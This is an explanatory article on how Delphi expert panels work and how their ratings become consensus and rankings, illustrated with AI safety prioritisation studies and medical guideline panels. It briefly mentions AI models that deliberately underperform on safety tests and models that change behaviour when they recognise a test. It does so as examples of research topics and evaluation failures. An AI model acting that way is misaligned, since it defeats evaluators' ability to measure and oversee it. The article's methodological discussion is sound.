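# Delphi panels for ranking AI safety practices, evaluations and research priorities

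## What is a Delphi panel, and why use one for AI safety?

A Delphi panel is a group of experts who anonymously rate the same items in two or more rounds. Between rounds, they see how the rest of the group answered. A round is one pass of the questionnaire through the group, and a panellist is anyone who answers at least one round. The items can be almost anything that experts have views on but nobody has good data about, such as the date of a technical breakthrough or the contents of a medical guideline. Researchers now also use these panels in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, to help decide which dangers and precautions deserve attention first.

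### Origins at RAND

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a US think tank that did much of its early work for the Air Force. RAND's first studies of expert opinion tried to improve the statistics used to combine separate judgements. Dalkey recounts in *The Delphi Method* (1969) that in 1953 he and his colleague Olaf Helmer introduced the practice of going back to the experts several times and showing them selected results from the previous round.

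According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further rounds, the answers ranged from 167 to 360, so the highest was about twice the lowest instead of a hundred times. Nobody could check the result, and the Air Force could not tell from the narrower range alone whether the experts had moved closer to the right number.

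The work stayed secret for years. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) made it public, and Khodyakov (2023), a RAND researcher, lists that paper as the first journal article on the method. The paper described the method's purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". The name came from RAND's internal label, "Project Delphi", and Dalkey thought it somewhat misleading because the procedure had little in common with an oracle. A long-range technology forecast by Helmer and Theodore Gordon then made the method popular with industry, and health researchers later used it to write clinical guidelines.

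### Four features and the problems behind them

Dalkey and Helmer designed Delphi as an alternative to committee discussion. In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) reviewed two decades of work by psychologists and identified three problems with group discussion. The member who talks most tends to sway the group, and influence over the group has no significant correlation with competence. Much of what people say in meetings is irrelevant or repetitive, and groups press their members to compromise. The classic Delphi has four features that address these problems, though Dalkey counted three because he treated the rounds and the feedback as one.

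Anonymity limits the influence of dominant speakers. Panellists answer separately, usually in writing, and never learn who gave which answer. A junior researcher can contradict a famous professor, and the professor can reconsider, without either of them losing face. The panel's membership need not be secret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks and lists many of them as authors, but neither fellow panellists nor readers can see which expert gave which rating.

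Repeated rounds let panellists reconsider their answers. A first answer may be rushed or based on a misread definition, and two experts can seem to disagree when they have only understood the question differently. Saeri and colleagues argue that a later round lets panellists clear up this artificial disagreement, so any disagreement that remains is more likely to be real.

Controlled feedback is the summary of ratings and reasons that the organisers show panellists between rounds. Panellists write these reasons, called rationales, beside their ratings. Dalkey wanted controlled feedback to reduce what he called noise, meaning talk that serves the interests of individuals or the group but does little to help solve the problem. Filtering out this noise gives the organisers considerable influence, because panellists see only the parts of each other's responses that the organisers pass on.

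The last feature is a statistical summary of the group's answers, which replaces a negotiated text. For numerical questions, Dalkey preferred the median, the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. If five experts answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 1,000, the median is 30, while the ordinary average is 220 because of the one extreme answer. A median can be calculated however much people disagree, so nobody has to compromise to produce a result. Dalkey considered a spread of opinions in the final round normal and made no particular attempt at unanimity.

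A typical exercise of the 1960s combined the four features. The organisers asked for a set of numbers, such as the years when certain technologies would arrive. They sent back the median and the interquartile range (the span that holds the middle half of the answers) and invited everyone to revise. Panellists whose answers still lay well outside the middle had to justify them. The organisers circulated a summary of these justifications, collected and circulated counter-arguments, and then asked for a final estimate. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967, the same Olaf Helmer) describes a version with four questionnaires. Many studies today are modified Delphis, which depart from this pattern, for example by starting from a prepared list of items or by adding a meeting.

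### How a Delphi differs from a survey, a committee and a tournament

Unlike a one-off survey, a Delphi has further rounds in which experts learn whether most of their peers disagree with them and weigh the reasons. Survey respondents may be just as expert and just as anonymous, but they answer without this feedback. A survey is cheaper and cannot lose people between rounds. It also records what experts thought before they saw the group's opinion, which is sometimes what a researcher wants to know.

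Committee members hear one another's reasons, and they can ask questions, interrupt and follow up, which a questionnaire allows only slowly or not at all. Dalkey himself presumed that people exchange far more information face to face. But rank, stamina and the wish to finish also affect the discussion, and the agreed text may conceal how much the members disagreed.

A forecasting tournament asks participants for the probabilities of future events and scores their answers against what happens. This gives participants a reason to be accurate and gives everyone else a record of who was. A Delphi panel normally keeps no such score. However, a tournament has this advantage only when there is an outcome to score. Saeri and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. Tournament organisers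 can score short-range questions within a few years, but for a question like that one they have to rely on unchecked judgement, as a Delphi panel does.

### Forecasts and priorities

Dalkey already distinguished between questions whose answers could be checked and those whose answers could not. He tried the method on "almanac" questions, whose answers the organisers knew and the participants did not, and on short-range economic predictions that could soon be checked. The median answer to these questions moved towards the truth more often than not, though the feedback may not have been the cause. For long-range social and technological questions, he wrote, one could say only that opinions converged.

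Ranking priorities requires value judgements as well as factual ones. Suppose a panel must decide whether AI-assisted fraud or the loss of privacy deserves more attention. The panellists need to estimate how many people each will hurt and how much money the victims will lose, which are factual questions. They also need to decide how much stolen money is as bad as a leaked medical history, which is a value judgement. Two panellists who agree on every fact can still rank the two risks differently, and no later event will show that either was mistaken.

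A single rating often mixes a forecast with a value judgement. Saeri and colleagues used a severity scale whose top step, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like privacy and democratic norms. The chance that AI-enabled weapons will kill over a million people by late 2030 is a forecast, and the outcome can be checked in 2031. Placing those deaths on the same step as a loss of $100 billion is a value judgement, built into the scale before any panellist answered. They concede that the thresholds may not match, and suggest that a lasting authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also describe the probabilities as summaries of what experts believe, which nobody has calibrated against real frequencies.

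The distinction matters because the simplest argument for trusting a group's median only works if the question has a true answer. Suppose the truth lies above the median. At least half of the panel answered at or below the median, and each of those answers is at least as far from the truth as the median is. The same holds in reverse if the truth lies below. So the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers are. Dalkey called this a very weak statement, and it is, since if all the panel's members err in the same direction, the median does too. A pure value judgement has no true answer from which to measure distance, so even this weak guarantee doesn't apply to it.

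Dalkey proposed a way round this difficulty in his 1969 report. He observed that executives who draw up a company's objectives would not accept that any other list would have been just as good, so they must presume that theirs is in some sense correct. If there is a correct answer in this weak sense, three things should follow: individual judgements should not be scattered evenly over the whole scale, as arbitrary ones would be; opinions should converge when people see feedback; and two very similar groups should reach similar results. All three can be tested, but passing the tests would not prove that a correct answer exists. People may converge because they dislike standing alone, and two similar groups may agree because they share a blind spot. Dalkey added that feedback seems to produce very little convergence when people express purely personal values. A persistent split in a Delphi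 panel may therefore mean that the panellists want different things, in which case more rounds will not help.

### What AI safety panels and surveys rank

In studies in this field, experts rate four types of item, the first of which is risks. Saeri and colleagues drew their list of 24 risks from an earlier review that had sorted 1,725 documented risks. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines each of the 24 in plain words. For example, "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" includes using AI to impersonate someone for gain.

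A safety practice is something an AI developer or evaluator does to reduce or measure risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers one example, the third-party audit, in which people from outside a company assess its safety and security. Experts on a Delphi panel may be asked how much a practice would help, how feasible it is, or both.

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and evaluation practices are the habits of the people who run these tests. In automated evaluations, evaluators use repeatable methods and score each test item without direct human judgement, often by having another language model do the marking (Australian Department of Industry, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, 2026). Other kinds include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points,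 and tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of bodies that work on AI measurement, treats both as separate from its guidance on automated tests. An evaluation practice can be as simple as stating in the published results exactly which version of a model the testers used. Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* lists unclear reporting among the common failures, along with models that change their behaviour when they recognise a test. According to the AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a project named Evals-Consensus has used a Delphi to agree on evaluation practices, with participants from government, industry and universities.

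Research topics are questions that somebody might pay scientists to work on, such as how to detect a model that deliberately underperforms on a safety test. The experts rate these topics before anyone has done the work, so they must guess its chances of success as well as its value.

### Why ask experts at all

Risk managers prefer to use records where they exist. An insurer, for example, estimates how often houses burn down by counting past fires. ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, advises organisations to weight the impact of each risk by its likelihood and to spend effort in proportion, which is easy to do when past cases have been counted. People can begin to count cases for some AI risks, such as fraud with faked voices and images, which already harms people every day. For others, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon, there is no series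 of past cases to calculate a rate from.

In his 1969 report, Dalkey divided the information used in decisions into knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it; speculation, which has almost none; and opinion, which covers the wide middle ground. Much of AI safety lies in that middle ground. The evidence also ages quickly, because a study of last year's models may not hold for this year's. Saeri and colleagues cite both scarce data and rapid change as reasons for choosing a Delphi. Specialists in evaluation have not settled on methods either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that its international partners agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but that there is no agreed best practice for doing so.

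Regulators and laboratories have limited money, staff and time, so they cannot treat 24 risks as equally urgent or wait for the data before setting priorities. They have to rely on someone's judgement. Relying on a single trusted adviser, as Dalkey observed, usually guarantees a certain uniformity, whereas a panel at least shows where equally qualified people disagree. Anonymity is also particularly useful in this field because some of the experts work for organisations with a commercial or political stake in the answer, and they may rate a risk more frankly when their employer cannot see the rating.

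None of this shows that a Delphi is the best way to collect such judgements. In *Delphi Assessment*, one of the harshest critiques of the method and published by RAND itself, Sackman (1974) concluded that the conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted more rigorous questionnaires to replace it. Those questionnaires would still collect opinions, so Sackman's objection to the procedure does not undermine the case for consulting experts.

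## How is a panel run, from the first list to the last round?

Organisers make most of the choices that shape a Delphi ranking before any panellist gives a rating. They decide what goes on the list, how to word it, whom to invite, which scale to use and when to stop. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) go through these choices in order in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, drawing on more than 40 of their own Delphi studies. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* is a well-documented example of the whole sequence from medicine. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) used a three-round Delphi to decide what researchers should report about studies that seek expert consensus, and they published what happened to the items during the process.

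### Building the list

In the classic form, the panellists supply the items. The organisers ask open questions, in a stage often called Round 0, and turn the answers into closed questions for round one. *International research priorities for integrated care and cross-boundary working*, a health study, began this way and then held two rounds of rating. Other organisers start from the literature. The *PRiSM project*, on palliative care for people living beyond cancer, gave its panel 105 questions and statements from a literature review.

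A prepared list saves the panellists time, but it gives whoever writes it a lot of influence over the ranking, because panellists cannot rank an item that nobody has listed. For example, a list of AI safety practices taken from companies' published policies would mostly contain things that companies already do or have promised to do.

Gattrell and colleagues began with 56 candidate items from a systematic review. Their steering committee, which directed the study, proposed nine more, voted on the candidates and discussed those with less than 80% support. Cutting and merging left 41 items for round one, and the committee sent panellists a list of what it had excluded. Panellists could also suggest additions, and seven new items went into round two.

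Merging items needs care because it changes how many places a topic can take in the ranking. Suppose a list contains third-party audits, red-teaming by outsiders, and model access for independent researchers. As separate items, they could fill three of the top five places. If the organisers combine them as "external scrutiny", they can fill only one, and a panellist who values audits but doubts red-teaming has to give a single blended rating. If the organisers leave overlapping items separate, though, the panel rates nearly the same thing twice. Gattrell and colleagues were still finding overlaps after the last round, when they reduced three items about reporting results to two.

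Each item should also make only one claim. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked European AI experts whether the EU's rules would hinder innovation and lead companies, investors and skilled workers to set up elsewhere. An expert who expected slower innovation but no relocation could explain this in the comment box but could not give an accurate number.

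### Choosing the panel and testing the questionnaire

Organisers normally pick panellists for their knowledge rather than at random. Helmer was wary of "extreme specialists" and preferred people with a broad view. The criteria vary a good deal. In *Guidance on Conducting and REporting DElphi Studies (CREDES) in palliative care*, Jünger, Payne and colleagues reviewed 30 Delphi studies that produced guidance on care for the seriously ill. Organisers selected people for their profession or stakeholder group in 24 of the studies, their workplace or field in 23, their clinical or academic expertise in 20, and their standing as recognised authorities in 11.

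The mix of panellists can determine the result. If a 30-person panel has 20 members from AI companies and 10 regulators, and all 20 company members rate an item 9 out of 9, the median is 9 whatever the regulators answer. Organisers who want to know whether different groups agree can put them on one panel, preferably in equal numbers. If they want to know how the groups differ, Khodyakov and colleagues suggest a separate panel for each. The final mix may differ from the invitation list because some kinds of expert are more likely than others to accept and to stay.

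Panel size depends mainly on whether the members talk to each other. A face-to-face meeting works with about 9 to 18 people and an online discussion with 40 to 60. A panel that only fills in questionnaires can have hundreds. Gattrell and colleagues aimed for about 40 so that they would still have 20 if half didn't respond, and 58 people completed the first round. They kept the steering committee off the panel, as Khodyakov and colleagues also advise.

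Before round one, many organisers send panellists a summary of the existing evidence. This gives lawyers and engineers a common starting point, but a summary that dwells on one danger may raise that danger's rating. Under the CREDES checklist, reproduced in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, researchers should therefore pilot all such material and examine its effect on experts' judgements.

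The questionnaire also needs a pilot, ideally several weeks before the start and with people who resemble the panellists. Ojanen and colleagues took their questions to an expert roundtable in Brussels in October 2023, where participants approved the general scope. When the panel filled in the questionnaire the following spring, some respondents still found the ranking questions hard to answer. Discussing the topics evidently doesn't test a questionnaire as well as completing it does. The pilot by Gattrell and colleagues had a different weakness, because its two testers were the project's founders and already knew the material.

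### Choosing the scale and the question

Medical panels often use a scale from 1 to 9, and other fields also use five or seven points. A scale with fewer points makes agreement more likely simply because there are fewer ways to differ. Panellists can instead rank the items, which forces them to choose but may make them invent differences between items they consider equal. Ojanen and colleagues' respondents complained of this, and the second round used ratings only.

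Rating and ranking can give different impressions of the same item. Most of Ojanen and colleagues' panel rated new forms of citizen participation in AI governance as desirable, and several panellists stressed their importance in comments. Yet they came last when the panel ranked a list of governance priorities. Ojanen and colleagues suspect that doubts about feasibility explain the low rank. The two results need not conflict, because panellists could want citizen participation and still want the other six priorities more.

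The choice of question matters at least as much. In the same panel, 86% called robust global AI governance by the end of the decade desirable or very desirable, but only 28% thought it likely or very likely. Such governance would rank near the top of a list sorted by desirability and much lower on one sorted by likelihood. Organisers who ask both questions need to say in advance which one the ranking will use, or how they will combine them.

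Organisers must also decide whether to offer "I don't know" as an answer. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend against it, arguing that panellists are experts who can give a best guess and revise it later. This advice suits a narrow topic better than a list that runs from cyberattacks to job losses, where few people know every item well and an uninformed guess counts as much as an informed one. Khodyakov and colleagues also mention the option of letting panellists skip items and reporting how many people answered each one.

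### Running the rounds

Panellists usually have one to eight weeks to complete a round. They work alone, rate every item and, in most studies, write a rationale for at least some of their ratings. Khodyakov and colleagues warn organisers not to call the exercise a survey. In their experience, the word confuses panellists, who don't expect to answer the same questions again, and lowers participation.

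The organisers then prepare the controlled feedback, which can take three to six weeks unless software does it for them. Good feedback shows each panellist the group's typical answer, the spread of answers and the panellist's own earlier rating. It also groups the rationales by rating, so someone who gave a practice a 3 can see why others gave it an 8. Ordinary survey software can't produce individual reports, so many panellists see only the group's result and have to remember their own ratings.

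Feedback may improve judgements or only bring them closer together, and its effect depends heavily on how the organisers summarise the panellists' rationales. If they condense 50 comments on an item into three lines, they may leave out the objection of the only panellist who has tried the practice. But giving every argument the same space can make one person's view look as common as a view shared by 30 people.

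Organisers often also reword items between rounds. This can clear up misunderstandings, but it makes later changes in the ratings harder to interpret, because panellists may have changed their minds or may be answering a different question. Gattrell and colleagues treated any item whose meaning had changed as new and showed panellists a table of the wording changes.

In the next round, panellists confirm or revise their ratings. To save time, some organisers stop asking about items that have already met the consensus rule, the numerical test for agreement. Gattrell and colleagues instead required an item to pass twice, with at least 80% support each time. Four items passed in round one and failed in round two. One of these, on reporting how patients and the public had taken part, had 87.5% support in the first round, 73.1% in the second and 76.0% in the third. If the organisers had stopped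 asking about it after the first round, it would have gone into the final checklist as an agreed item.

### When to stop

The simplest plan is to fix the number of rounds in advance, usually at two or three. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend this because the final results can then include disagreement as well as agreement. The organisers still need to decide how to handle items on which the panel remains split, and they might stop while opinions are still changing.

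Others continue until the panel agrees. *Generating Consensus on Good Practices in the Care of Portuguese Internal Medicine*, for example, let the number of rounds depend on the consensus reached. This risks what methodologists call forced consensus, in which dissenters give way because they want the process to end. Suppose support for an item rises from 60% to 70% to 81% over three rounds and the threshold is 80%. A panel with two fixed rounds would leave the item out, while one that continues until it agrees would include it. The percentages don't show whether a better argument persuaded some opponents in the third round or they just wanted to finish.

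A third option is to stop when the answers are stable, meaning that they hardly change from one round to the next, whether or not the panellists agree. A panel that splits evenly between ratings of 2 and 9 in two successive rounds has finished, and its disagreement is worth reporting. The organisers must define "hardly change" beforehand, including whether it applies to individuals or only to the group. If ten panellists raise a rating and ten others lower it by as much, the average stays the same although 20 people have changed their minds. Gattrell and colleagues used a looser definition, under which agreement on an item was stable if it passed the threshold in at least two rounds, so it could fall from 98% to 81% and still qualify. They had planned three rounds, with the option of more, and did not treat consensus as a reason to stop.

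The organisers may change the outcome even after the last round. In Gattrell and colleagues' study, the panel did not agree on the item about patients and the public, but all 11 members of the steering committee voted to restore it. They argued that patient involvement is essential in many consensus studies, and they regard the committee's independence from the panel as a strength. They may be right, but on this item the published checklist records the committee's view, not the panel's, and readers can tell only because Gattrell and colleagues printed the percentages.

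### What "modified" can mean

Ten of the publications that Jünger and colleagues reviewed called their method a "modified" Delphi, but only two specified the modification. Another nine modified the method without using the word. Readers can therefore learn very little from the label alone. Often it means only that the organisers started from a prepared list, as in the PRiSM project.

In health care, "modified Delphi" often refers to the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, developed to judge when a medical treatment is suitable for a patient. A small panel first receives a review of the evidence, and each member rates every case alone on a scale from 1 to 9. The members then meet for a day or two, with their own ratings and the group's in front of them, to discuss the cases they disagree on and rate those cases again. A meeting clears up misunderstandings faster than a questionnaire. But even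 if the ratings stay private, everyone in the room knows who is arguing for what, which brings back the group pressures that Delphi was meant to remove. A good moderator can limit these pressures. RAND's online platform, ExpertLens, goes further by replacing the meeting with a discussion board where panellists use code names.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose a Delphi with a workshop for judging AI companies' safety frameworks. These are the policies in which companies explain how they intend to keep catastrophic risks from their most advanced systems at an acceptable level. Experts would grade each framework from A to F on seven criteria:

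- credibility, or how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it
- robustness to uncertainty
- feasibility
- the likelihood that the company will comply
- the empowerment of the staff who carry it out
- transparency
- external scrutiny

The experts would also give reasons for their grades. They would then receive the combined grades and an anonymous summary of the reasons, discuss both in a workshop, and revise their grades if they wished. The organisers could repeat these steps until the experts agreed, but Alaga and colleagues do not consider that necessary. A final report would set out where the experts agreed and disagreed, and give an overall assessment of the framework.

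Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure takes a lot of time and coordination, which may lead to low response rates, and that participants may move towards the "leading" experts instead of the strongest arguments. The workshop makes the second problem worse, because it identifies the people behind the anonymous summaries. Each expert must also give 35 grades before the workshop, for five frameworks on seven criteria. Grading the 21 detailed indicators behind the criteria would require 105, which Alaga and colleagues think would often take too long. As a less demanding alternative, they suggest a survey, preferably with more than 20 participants, which would produce an average grade for each criterion without any discussion.

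The workshop seems most worthwhile where graders have read the same vague commitment differently. There is no evidence yet of how often this would happen, because the paper contains only sample grades for five hypothetical frameworks. Alaga and colleagues doubt that the seven criteria are equally important but give them no weights, so anyone ranking companies by these grades would have to decide whether an A for transparency makes up for an E for credibility.

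A real-time Delphi replaces separate rounds with a website that panellists can visit at any time. They see the current median, spread and comments, and can change their answers until the organisers close the site. Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease described this method in 2006. Khodyakov and colleagues cite research in which it gave results similar to those of ordinary rounds, and fewer panellists may drop out. But the first panellists to log in have little or no feedback to react to, and their answers shape what later panellists see. This makes it a poor choice for measuring how feedback changes opinions.

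### The policy Delphi

Unlike the other forms, a policy Delphi is used to find the full range of opinion on a policy question and the reasons behind the disagreements. Organisers recruit people with opposing views, sometimes extreme ones, and ask them to rate options for things like desirability and feasibility. Panellists can propose new options as they go. As in the classic procedure, they see the group's ratings and may change their own.

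Ojanen and colleagues chose this form for their study of European AI governance. In April 2024 they invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two people answered the first round, which covered AI's risks and the likely course of policy, and 19 answered the second, which covered specific policy options. Only 12 took part in both, so the panel had 29 members in all.

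The study departed from normal practice in two ways. The second questionnaire referred to general findings from the first round but did not give the full results, and it asked new questions instead of repeating the old ones. New experts, who had no earlier answers to revise, could also join in the second round. Ojanen and colleagues said they wanted as many perspectives as possible and had too much material to send back. Because nobody rated the same item twice, the study is close to being two linked surveys. It cannot show which disagreements would have remained if the experts had exchanged reasons, but feedback had little influence on the agreement it found.

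Ojanen and colleagues found more of that agreement than they had expected. In the first round, 81% of the panel thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. In the second, the panel considered what would keep the EU's AI Act effective as the technology changes. 84% thought it important that the authorities enforcing the Act have sufficient resources, compared with 50% for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under official supervision. Four-fifths opposed continued reliance on self-regulation by industry, but only one of the 19 respondents in that round came from industry, so this figure is weak evidence of what companies think.

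Panellists gave similar estimates of how serious AI's risks were, but their written comments showed that some had in mind near-term harms to society and others long-term threats to human existence. A ranking based only on the ratings would not have shown this disagreement.

### Registration and reporting guides

Organisers who choose a threshold or merge two items after seeing the ratings can end up with the version they like best, even if they mean to be honest. Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting data, researchers enter their plan in an independent public registry, such as the Open Science Framework, which records the date. Khodyakov and colleagues want researchers to decide in advance on the number of rounds, the consensus rule, any changes to items between rounds, and how to treat missing answers. Gattrell and colleagues registered their project in January 2022, nine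 months before round one opened, and later reported where they had departed from the plan. In Jünger and colleagues' review, only 22 of the 30 studies had set a criterion for consensus beforehand.

Jünger and colleagues wrote CREDES, which covers how to conduct and report a Delphi, in response to gaps like this one. Under its guidance on consensus, researchers should state in advance what will happen to each item in the next round, what threshold will end the process, and what they will do if the panel agrees or doesn't.

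ACCORD, a 35-item checklist that Gattrell and colleagues developed through a Delphi, covers only reporting. Researchers who follow it state who selected the panellists, what feedback the panellists received, whether items stayed on the list after passing, and whether the steering committee took part in the decisions. They also list every item they changed or removed, and say when and why. For a ranking of AI safety practices, this would show readers which practices the organisers had merged.

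These guides were not written with AI in mind. Gattrell and colleagues intended ACCORD for health research, not the social sciences, but the later *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* says that researchers in related fields may find it useful. The DELPHISTAR standard, published in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (2024), has a wider scope that includes the social sciences.

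Khodyakov and colleagues' manual ends with a tool for judging finished studies in any field. Appraisers answer 16 questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Four core questions concern anonymity, repeated rounds, statistical summaries and controlled feedback, and a "no" to any of them should lower the study's overall quality rating by at least one level on a four-level scale. Ojanen and colleagues' study would probably not get a "yes" on two of the four, which require panellists to rate the same items at least twice and to see their own earlier answers beside the group's. Appraisers may make some allowance for the type of Delphi. The highest rating means only that a study gives a reasonable picture of what its panellists think.

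## How do ratings become a consensus and a ranking?

After the last round, the organisers have a table of ratings, with a row for each panellist and a column for each item. They then have to decide which items the panel agreed on and in what order to list them. Each decision has several accepted methods, which often give different results.

Suppose ten panellists rate three safety practices from 1 (not important) to 5 (essential). Seven give practice A a 5, two give it a 2 and one gives it a 1. All ten give practice B a 4. Four give practice C a 5, four give it a 4 and two give it a 3.

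| | Practice A | Practice B | Practice C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Median | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Share rating it 4 or 5 | 70% | 100% | 80% |
| Share rating it 5 | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Interquartile range | 3 | 0 | 1 |

C ranks first by mean, A by median, and B by the share of panellists who rated it 4 or higher. By the share of 5s, A ranks first and B last. All of these rankings are calculated correctly. A's median would still be 5 even if all three of its critics had given it a 1. B has the largest share of ratings at 4 or above because no panellist objects to it, though none considers it essential. An organiser who favoured any one of the three practices could choose a defensible statistic that ranks it first.

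### The common consensus rules

Most consensus rules combine a cut-off on the scale with a minimum share of panellists. If 80% of the panel must rate an item 4 or 5, B and C pass and A fails. If the minimum is 70%, the result for A depends on the exact wording of the rule. *Consensus on pre-operative total knee replacement education and prehabilitation recommendations* accepted items that at least 70% of respondents rated important or very important, so A would pass. *Towards enhanced telephone triage for chest pain* required more than 70%, so A would fail.

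In a small panel, percentages look more precise than they are. With ten panellists, thresholds of 75% and 80% both require eight people to agree. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* used a threshold of 85% because its panel was small, which would require nine people in a panel of ten.

The share also depends on whom the organisers count. If A's three critics had skipped the question, its support would be seven out of seven. *Consensus on the management of intracranial germ-cell tumours* (Murray, Bartels and colleagues, 2015) required 70% agreement among at least 60% of respondents, so support from 42% of respondents could be enough.

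Some organisers also limit the share of low ratings. According to *How to reach agreement* (Webbe, Allin and colleagues, 2023), the best-described rule of this kind requires 70% of ratings on a nine-point scale to be between 7 and 9, and no more than 15% to be between 1 and 3. A similar limit would exclude A, which 30% of the panel rated 1 or 2. Other organisers require every stakeholder group to reach the threshold separately, as *An international Delphi consensus process to determine a common data element* did for research on frailty.

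A different kind of rule tests how close together the ratings are, whatever their level. For example, the organisers may require 80% of ratings to lie within one point of the median. All of C's ratings do, so it passes. But only 40% of them lie exactly on the median, so C fails if the organisers count only identical answers as agreement. The looser rule is easy to meet on a short scale. If the median is 3 on a five-point scale, every rating from 2 to 4 counts, and random answers would fall in that range 60% of the time. On a nine-point scale, the figure would be 33%.

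Organisers can also set a maximum for the interquartile range. With a limit of 1, B and C pass and A fails. This range covers only the middle half of the ratings, so it can miss a dissenting minority. If eight panellists give an item a 5 and two give it a 1, the interquartile range is 0, the same as if all ten had agreed. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025) set a useful second condition, that the standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from the mean, must not exceed 1.5. The item with two 1s has a standard deviation of at least 1.6, so it would fail.

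In *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues set no minimum rating for an item to pass. Their panel of 50 rated guidance for projects in which several teams analyse the same data. An item passed if its median rating was at least 6 and its interquartile range at most 2. Two items passed although each had received a rating of 1, the strongest possible disagreement. When a peer reviewer asked why there was no minimum, Aczel and colleagues replied that the median and interquartile range show a panel's general thinking better than outliers do. That is reasonable if one person in 50 dissents, but the same rule could also pass an item that ten of the 50 had rated 1. The reviewer also noticed that the spreadsheet formulas had left out the last few experts, but correcting them made no substantial difference to the results.

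### How researchers choose a rule

Many researchers don't state a rule for consensus. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Ninety-eight claimed to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, 64 of them in advance. Researchers concluded that their panel had reached consensus in 86 studies, but they had set a threshold beforehand in only 42 of these. In the other 44, they may have chosen one after seeing the ratings.

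Delphi researchers who state a rule for consensus choose from many measures. Von der Gracht (2012), in *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, counted 15 types of measure for consensus or stability. He also found that some researchers had made mistakes in their statistical tests or used tests whose assumptions their data did not meet.

*How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) covers 287 more recent studies. In 81% of them, the researchers defined consensus as a percentage of the panel, with thresholds from 40% to 100%. In 129 studies they counted two neighbouring points on the scale as agreement, and in 40 they counted only one. In another 35, the report did not make clear which ratings counted, so a reader cannot tell what a threshold of 75% meant. Practice as a whole is probably worse than these figures suggest, because Schifano and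 Niederberger excluded 194 of the 490 studies they checked for having an unclear consensus rule or for not making clear whether they were Delphi studies at all.

The median threshold in both reviews was 75%, and researchers now cite that number as a reason for their own choice. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026) set its threshold at 80% and cited the 75% reported by Diamond and colleagues. But that figure only describes what earlier researchers did, and is not evidence that items with 75% support are sounder than items with 70%. Some rules also look stricter than they are. *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture* requires 80% of panellists to rate an item 4 or 5 and the median rating to be at least 4. The second condition is redundant, because the median cannot be below 4 if 80% of the ratings are 4 or 5.

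The choice of consensus rule greatly affects which items pass. Webbe and colleagues applied nine published rules to the final ratings of two finished Delphi studies, each meant to settle which outcomes every clinical trial in a field should report. The strictest rule passed seven of 87 outcomes in the study of gastroschisis, a birth defect of the abdominal wall, and five of 114 in the study of newborn care. The most lenient rule passed 39 and 44.

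A rule's strictness depended on which scores it counted as support and how much opposition it allowed, as well as on the percentage it required. One of the two most lenient rules required over 80% support but counted scores from 6 to 9. A rule that required just over 70% support passed only 27 and 24 outcomes, because it counted scores from 7 and limited the opposition. Results varied even more when Khodyakov and colleagues tested five types of consensus measure. Depending on the type, their panel had reached consensus on almost every question or on none.

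### Consensus, stability and importance

Consensus is how closely the ratings in one round agree, stability is how little they change between rounds, and importance is how high they are. An item can have any one of these without the others, and a ranking of priorities should be based mainly on importance.

If all ten panelists rate an item 1, they agree completely that it doesn't matter. In the chest pain study, an item could therefore reach consensus if more than 70% of the panel rated it 4 or 5, or if more than 70% rated it 1 or 2. The software study tested for support separately, and counted an item as supported if more than 51% of the panel rated it 4 or 5. Under those rules, an item with ten ratings of 3 would reach consensus but not be supported, while Practice A would be supported despite lacking consensus.

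A consensus rule often does little to set priorities, because panellists find it easy to call things important. *Using Delphi methodology in the development of a new patient-reported outcome measure* (Hepworth and Rowe, 2018) describes a panel meant to shorten a list of questions for stroke survivors with damaged vision. The panel reached consensus on 56.5% of the items, and in every case agreed to keep the item. Hepworth and Rowe concluded that they needed other methods to shorten the list. A panel on AI safety could easily have the same problem, since few experts will say that a precaution is unimportant.

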